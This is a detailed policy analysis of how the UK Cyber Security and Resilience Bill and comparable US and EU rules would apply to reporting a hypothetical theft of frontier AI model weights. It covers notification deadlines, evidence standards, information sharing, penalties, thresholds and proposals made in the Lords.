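The American laws would add very little, because a developer would have to report the example theft to either state only if somebody came to harm. That condition applies to foreign developers too. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would cover a London developer with customers there. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is not limited to companies based in California.

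A London developer that sold only to British customers would have no duty under any of the four. One that sold in the EU without signing the code would probably have none either, if the Act's narrower definition of a serious incident prevailed. Only British law is likely to require these companies to report the theft.

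## Deadlines and thresholds for a theft found months later

A company that has to report a theft under the Bill must send an initial notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours. Both periods start when the company is first aware that a notifiable incident has occurred or is occurring, so a company that discovers the example theft four months late can still report it on time.

The current limit is 72 hours after a company becomes aware of an incident, according to Macfarlanes' *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progresses through Parliament*. The 2018 Regulations also require notification "without undue delay", but the Bill as introduced left those words out. A company that had all the facts after two hours could therefore wait until the deadline. In August, Baroness Harding proposed adding the words to the Bill, according to UK Parliament's published amendments.

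The NCSC would also hear about incidents sooner. Regulators now pass reports on to it, but the Bill would require the company to send the NCSC a copy when it notifies the regulator. Narayan told MPs that the initial notification would be "light touch" and would allow both bodies to offer help faster. Many companies doubt that they can meet the 24-hour deadline, according to SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*.

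### When the clock starts

Suppose the new duties are in force by 2028 and the victim is an AI developer whose online service counts as cloud computing. Its model is very good at breaking into computer networks, so the theft probably meets both conditions for reporting. The group copies the weights between 3 and 23 January 2028. The developer discovers the theft in three steps, and the table shows the deadlines that would apply if the time limit ran from each step.

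| What the developer learns | When | Initial notification due | Full notification due |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd traffic.** About 2 terabytes went to an unfamiliar server in January | Tuesday 23 May, 9am | Wednesday 24 May, 9am | Friday 26 May, 9am |
| **Intrusion.** Somebody used a stolen administrator's password to enter the storage system that holds the weights | Thursday 25 May, 3pm | Friday 26 May, 3pm | Sunday 28 May, 3pm |
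| **Copying.** The storage logs show that the intruder copied every file of weights | Tuesday 30 May, 11am | Wednesday 31 May, 11am | Friday 2 June, 11am |

The reporting deadline does not start to run when the developer notices the odd traffic, because the traffic could be a forgotten backup and the developer does not yet know that anything has harmed its systems.

The confirmed intrusion probably starts the notification period. The developer now knows that an intruder entered a system its live service relies on, which meets the first condition. The second condition requires only that a significant impact be likely, and the developer knows that the intruder could read the weights and that an amount of data matching their size left the network in January. If it waited for the storage logs before counting the notification period, its initial notification could be almost five days late.

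European guidance on personal data breaches treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, as the developer was by 25 May. The Bill also assumes that companies will report before they know everything, because the initial notification needs only "brief details" and the full one only what the company knows. The developer could still object that being aware of a theft means knowing about it, and that it only suspected one until 30 May. The Bill uses only the word "aware", while the EU code of practice expressly accepts a reasonable suspicion.

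A cloud provider storing the weights for a customer might become aware later, because it may not know that the files are a leading model. Its reporting period might then start only when the customer explained what the files were, unless the intruder had reached so many customers' files that the impact was likely to be significant anyway.

A company could try to delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The reporting duty does not clearly prevent this, but a company that ignored a warning for weeks might breach its separate duty to manage security risks. Conservative MP Bradley Thomas asked what would happen if a regulator later decided that a notification should have come sooner. In the debate reproduced by TheyWorkForYou, Narayan expected regulators to publish guidance on timing and to consider timeliness when assessing a company, but not as the main factor.

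A theft could also happen before the new duties begin and be discovered afterwards. The wording would cover it, since the duty depends on when the company becomes aware that an incident "has occurred". But courts presume that new legal duties do not apply to past events unless the law is clear, so the regulations that start the duties should make clear whether they cover earlier thefts.

### If the logs cannot show what left

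Many companies delete detailed logs after a few months. If the developer kept them for 90 days, the last records of the copying disappeared on 22 April, a month before anybody looked for them. Summaries of network traffic might survive longer, but they show how much data left, not which files were taken.

The Bill does not specify how sure a company must be that a past theft happened. A sensible standard is the civil courts' test of whether something is more likely than not. By that standard, the developer should report if the intruder could open the weights and the outgoing traffic matches their size. If the traffic summaries show that only a few gigabytes left, the intruder did not take the whole model but could have taken the code used to train it.

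If the summaries are missing too, the developer knows only that a stranger could have copied the weights. It could honestly argue that a significant impact is possible but not likely. A data centre operator that lost control of its own systems could not argue this, because the test for operators includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact.

A company with poor records is therefore less likely to have to report. The duty to manage risks only partly corrects this. A regulator could treat the lack of logs for a company's most valuable files as a security failure, but it would first have to find out about the intrusion.

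### What each notification contains

The initial notification gives the company's name, the service concerned and brief details of the incident. The full notification adds the following, so far as the company knows it:

- when the incident happened, how long it lasted and whether it is continuing
- the nature of the incident
- its actual or likely impact, including any impact across borders
- details of any incident at another regulated person that caused it
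- anything else that the company thinks would help the regulator to respond

No item requires the developer to say what the stolen files were or what a thief could do with them. A developer that wanted to be helpful would explain this under the heading of impact, but another might write that an intruder had copied some stored data and that no customer lost service. That description would be accurate, but the Information Commission would learn very little from it, and the developer would breach the duty if it left out a likely impact it knew about.

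The full notification may also be due too early to be complete. In the timeline, it is due on Sunday 28 May, during a bank holiday weekend, but the developer does not confirm the copying until Tuesday. The Bill as introduced does not require the developer to send an update. The Information Commission would have to ask for one, and might not know that there was new information to request.

Harding proposed a final report within a month of the full notification, covering the incident's cause, its severity and the company's response. Regulators could also have requested an intermediate report, as could the AI Security Institute for digital service providers. This would have given the institute, which tests AI models for the government, a direct way to ask about stolen weights. The Lords seem not to have adopted the proposal, because Business Quarter was still describing a system of two notifications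 in late November.

### Who may see the report

The table shows how the Bill as introduced lets the authorities share what a digital service provider has reported.

| Recipient | When the authorities may share | What they must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Other regulated persons | When it is necessary to prevent similar incidents | Confidential information, and anything that may harm a regulated person's security or commercial interests |
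| Foreign authorities | When the incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on systems behind digital services in their country | The same |
| The public | When publicity would help to manage the incident or prevent another, or is otherwise in the public interest | Anything that may harm a regulated person's security interests |

The Information Commission may tell the public about the incident itself or direct the company to do so. A regulated person that receives details of somebody else's incident must get the authorities' consent before passing them on, as well as the consent of any other regulated person the details identify.

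Despite these limits, Spencer told the Commons committee that some companies were worried about regulators' powers to share information, and he asked for reassurance about safeguards. A developer has particular reason to worry because a useful report on stolen weights would have to include how the thieves reached them, and another group could use the same method if the weakness remained.

A group that has stolen from one AI developer may well target others next. Most of those developers would not be regulated persons, so the authorities could not send them details of the theft under the power to warn others. The NCSC could still publish general advice or contact the developers as part of its ordinary work.

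### Penalties

Regulators can currently fine an organisation up to £17 million. Under the Bill as introduced, the maximum for serious breaches, including failure to report an incident, would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnover above £425 million, so a technology company with turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million. For lesser breaches, such as failing to register, the maximum would be £10 million or 2 per cent.

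A fine must be appropriate and proportionate, so a company with a reasonable argument that a theft had no significant impact in the UK would be unlikely to pay near the maximum. The larger penalties should therefore have the most effect on companies that know they have to report and would prefer not to.

Baroness Morgan proposed in August that regulators should also be able to fine senior executives personally if a failure to report happened with their consent or through their neglect. The proposal, which appears in an earlier list from UK Parliament, would have affected the people who usually decide whether to report. Executives made that decision at OpenAI in 2023.

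### Telling customers about the theft

The 2018 Regulations do not require anyone to tell customers about an incident. Clause 16 of the Bill would require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to do so, but not other operators of essential services. After sending the full notification, the provider or operator would have to work out which customers the incident has probably harmed and tell them as soon as reasonably practicable.

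Suppose the developer is unregulated and rents storage from a regulated cloud provider, which discovers the theft and judges it notifiable. If the reporting period starts on Thursday 25 May, the provider might send its full notification on Sunday and tell the developer on the following Tuesday. Even after being told, the developer would have no duty under the Bill to report the theft to anyone.

The flaw in this arrangement is that the provider reports the theft, but only the developer knows that the stolen files were a model capable of breaking into company networks. The provider has already sent its full notification, perhaps describing the loss as a large set of files belonging to one customer. The Information Commission could contact the developer, but the Bill does not require the provider to consult its customer before it reports.

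The developer might not hear from the provider, because the duty to tell customers applies only to incidents that the provider has to report. If the provider decided the theft was not significant because it affected one customer and interrupted nothing, it would have no duty under clause 16. The developer would then depend on its contract with the provider, or on data protection law if the files contained personal data.

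Harding proposed that providers tell customers within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and advise them on what to do. In the example, the developer would have heard by Friday afternoon instead of the following Tuesday, giving it more time to change passwords and check whether the intruders were still in its own systems. But a provider knows least on the first day and might alarm customers whose files were safe. Thomas raised a similar concern about notices so vague that they only cause worry.

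Customers must also believe the notice. Business Quarter reports that 46 per cent of 1,000 UK adults surveyed had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, which published the survey, sells email software and has an interest in the result. But a message urging a developer's staff to log in and check their storage looks much like a phishing email, so a provider should agree in advance on a way for customers to verify it.

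### The thresholds that ministers have yet to set

Secondary legislation will set how serious an incident must be in each sector before it has to be reported. In June 2026 the government promised in factsheets to consult on technical thresholds and to phase in the new duties, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). It does not appear to have published draft thresholds by early December, so it has given no official indication of how much loss of confidentiality would require a report.

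techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) complained that the Bill left substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance, which would determine whether the regime was proportionate and workable. ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* welcomed the promised consultation and asked for it to set out clearly both the requirements and their intended outcomes.

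Ministers could measure a loss of confidentiality in several ways, with very different results for the theft of one developer's weights from a cloud provider:

- **Number of users.** The ICO's current guidance uses more than 15,000 UK users. A similar threshold would exclude the theft, however dangerous the model.
- **Financial loss.** A threshold such as the ICO's £850,000 would probably include the theft of a leading model, provided that it counted the developer's commercial losses and not only damage to property.
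- **Suspected malice.** The EU uses this for cloud providers. It would include the theft, along with many small thefts of no wider importance.
- **Type of data.** Ministers could provide that losing certain data, such as the weights of a leading model, is always significant.

Only a threshold based on the type of data would spare a company from having to estimate a model's value or a foreign state's intentions within a day. Compromised data is already one of the factors in the Bill, so such a threshold would fit the existing test.

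However, a threshold determines only whether an impact is significant, so it would not cover theft from a developer that is not a regulated person, or from a research network that is not part of a regulated service. To cover those thefts, ministers would have to use their wider power in Part 3 to add AI development to the regime, or ask Parliament for a new law.

### The case for naming the theft of weights

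Under the ICO's current guidance, an outage that affects 800,000 UK users for one hour is substantial enough to report, even if service is then fully restored. A developer cannot retrieve a stolen model, and the thief in the example can use the weights for years. A test that concentrates on disruption therefore gives too little importance to the more lasting harm.

The government could also act on an early report. The NCSC could look for the same intruders at other companies. The developer still has the original model and could use it to search for flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies rely on. Suppliers could then fix the flaws the thief was most likely to find. This work is most useful before the thief starts an attack. In the example, the thief already has a four-month lead, which makes any further delay more harmful.

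Evidence to the Commons committee supports this argument, although it concerned other kinds of attack. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, David Cook of the law firm DLA Piper said that regulators currently cannot see an intruder who sits in a network and waits. Spencer cited the previous government's argument that a report on how a breach happened helps other organisations prepare for similar attacks. The House of Lords committee that Martin described in November thought the public lacked a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran, including cyber attacks.

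Naming the theft would also make the duty easier to apply. The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths made this argument about ransomware, saying that companies spend time in the first 24 hours debating definitions when they should be containing the attack. Companies would have the same debate about stolen weights, and it would be harder because they have less experience to draw on. But a provision on weights would have to change the reporting test, because the definition of an incident already covers the example theft.

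### The case against

The most common objection to wider reporting is that regulators will receive too many reports. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2 warned of this, and techUK illustrated it with its phishing example. Mehta also told MPs that companies report too little under the current rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto described the many incidents and false alarms companies handle each day. Regulators may also struggle to recruit enough qualified staff to read the reports.

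Narayan replied that only "meaningful incidents" would be reportable and that the thresholds would make this clear. The reply is convincing for phishing in most sectors, but it was not about stolen weights. Ministers do not appear to have said whether the thresholds will mention them.

The objection is weak against a rule limited to the weights of leading models, because few companies hold them and a confirmed theft is much clearer than a suspicious email. It is much stronger against a rule on all trade secrets, such as the EU's, which also covers price lists. A rule on all model weights would be too broad as well, because even a shop's sales forecasting model has weights.

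Ministers would therefore need a way to identify leading models. They could use the amount of computing power used in training, as the EU and California do, though this would miss small models that are dangerous in a specialised way. A cloud provider would not know how much computing power a customer had used, but it could ask customers to declare leading models when they sign a contract.

UK Finance, which represents banks and other financial firms, told MPs that many firms already report cyber incidents under several regimes and that further reporting requirements risk adding work without making anyone safer. If thieves took staff records along with the weights, a regulated developer in London might have to notify the Information Commission under both network security and data protection law, and the EU's AI Office under the code of practice. The same few people would probably be writing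 the reports and trying to remove the intruders.

Duplication justifies simplifying reporting, but it is a weak reason to exempt a serious kind of theft from it. The opposition's new clause 7 would have required ministers to review the reporting burden within a year and publish proposals for a single reporting channel. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who had worked on a similar project to coordinate regulators of AI in the NHS, called building one "incredibly difficult". Lord Clement-Jones went further and proposed replacing the twelve regulators with one Office for Cyber Resilience, although companies would still have had to report separately under data protection law and to the EU.

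A more fundamental objection is that this law exists to protect services. The government's speaker described the Bill's purpose as keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS protected, according to the speech recorded by Westminster Brief. On this view, the theft of a model is a matter for the police, the intelligence agencies or a separate law on AI. The Information Commission also has no special expertise in judging what a stolen model can do.

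The Bill has already moved partly away from that purpose, because it counts compromised data even when no service stops. If a ransomware gang's theft of confidential data belongs in the regime, as Narayan argued, so does the theft of a model that a regulated service runs on. The objection is stronger for an unreleased model on a research network, because no service depends on it yet. The case for a duty to report that theft would rest almost entirely on national security, and Parliament should openly decide whether to impose one instead of leaving the question to a threshold.

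### Proposals on frontier AI in the Lords

Several peers tried to use the Bill to deal with the most capable AI systems (frontier AI), but the August amendments did not mention the theft of weights. Lord Tarassenko proposed that digital service providers relying on AI should follow guidance from the AI Security Institute when managing security risks. This might have improved protection for weights, but it would not have created a duty to report their loss.

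Lord Clement-Jones proposed a much stronger "last-resort" power. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency, if an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Failing to prepare for such an order would have been a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Operators would have had to report on the incident before restarting.

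That reporting requirement would not have covered the example theft, because it applied only after a shutdown, and people carried out the theft without any AI system failing. If the thief later used the stolen model to attack British hospitals, the attack might have met the definition of an emergency, but a British shutdown order would not have stopped a copy running on the thief's computers abroad.

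Howse reported that ministers were considering a different power in September, which would restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Such a power could keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would make the theft of that model's weights more serious, because the thief would have a capability that the government had withheld from almost everyone else.
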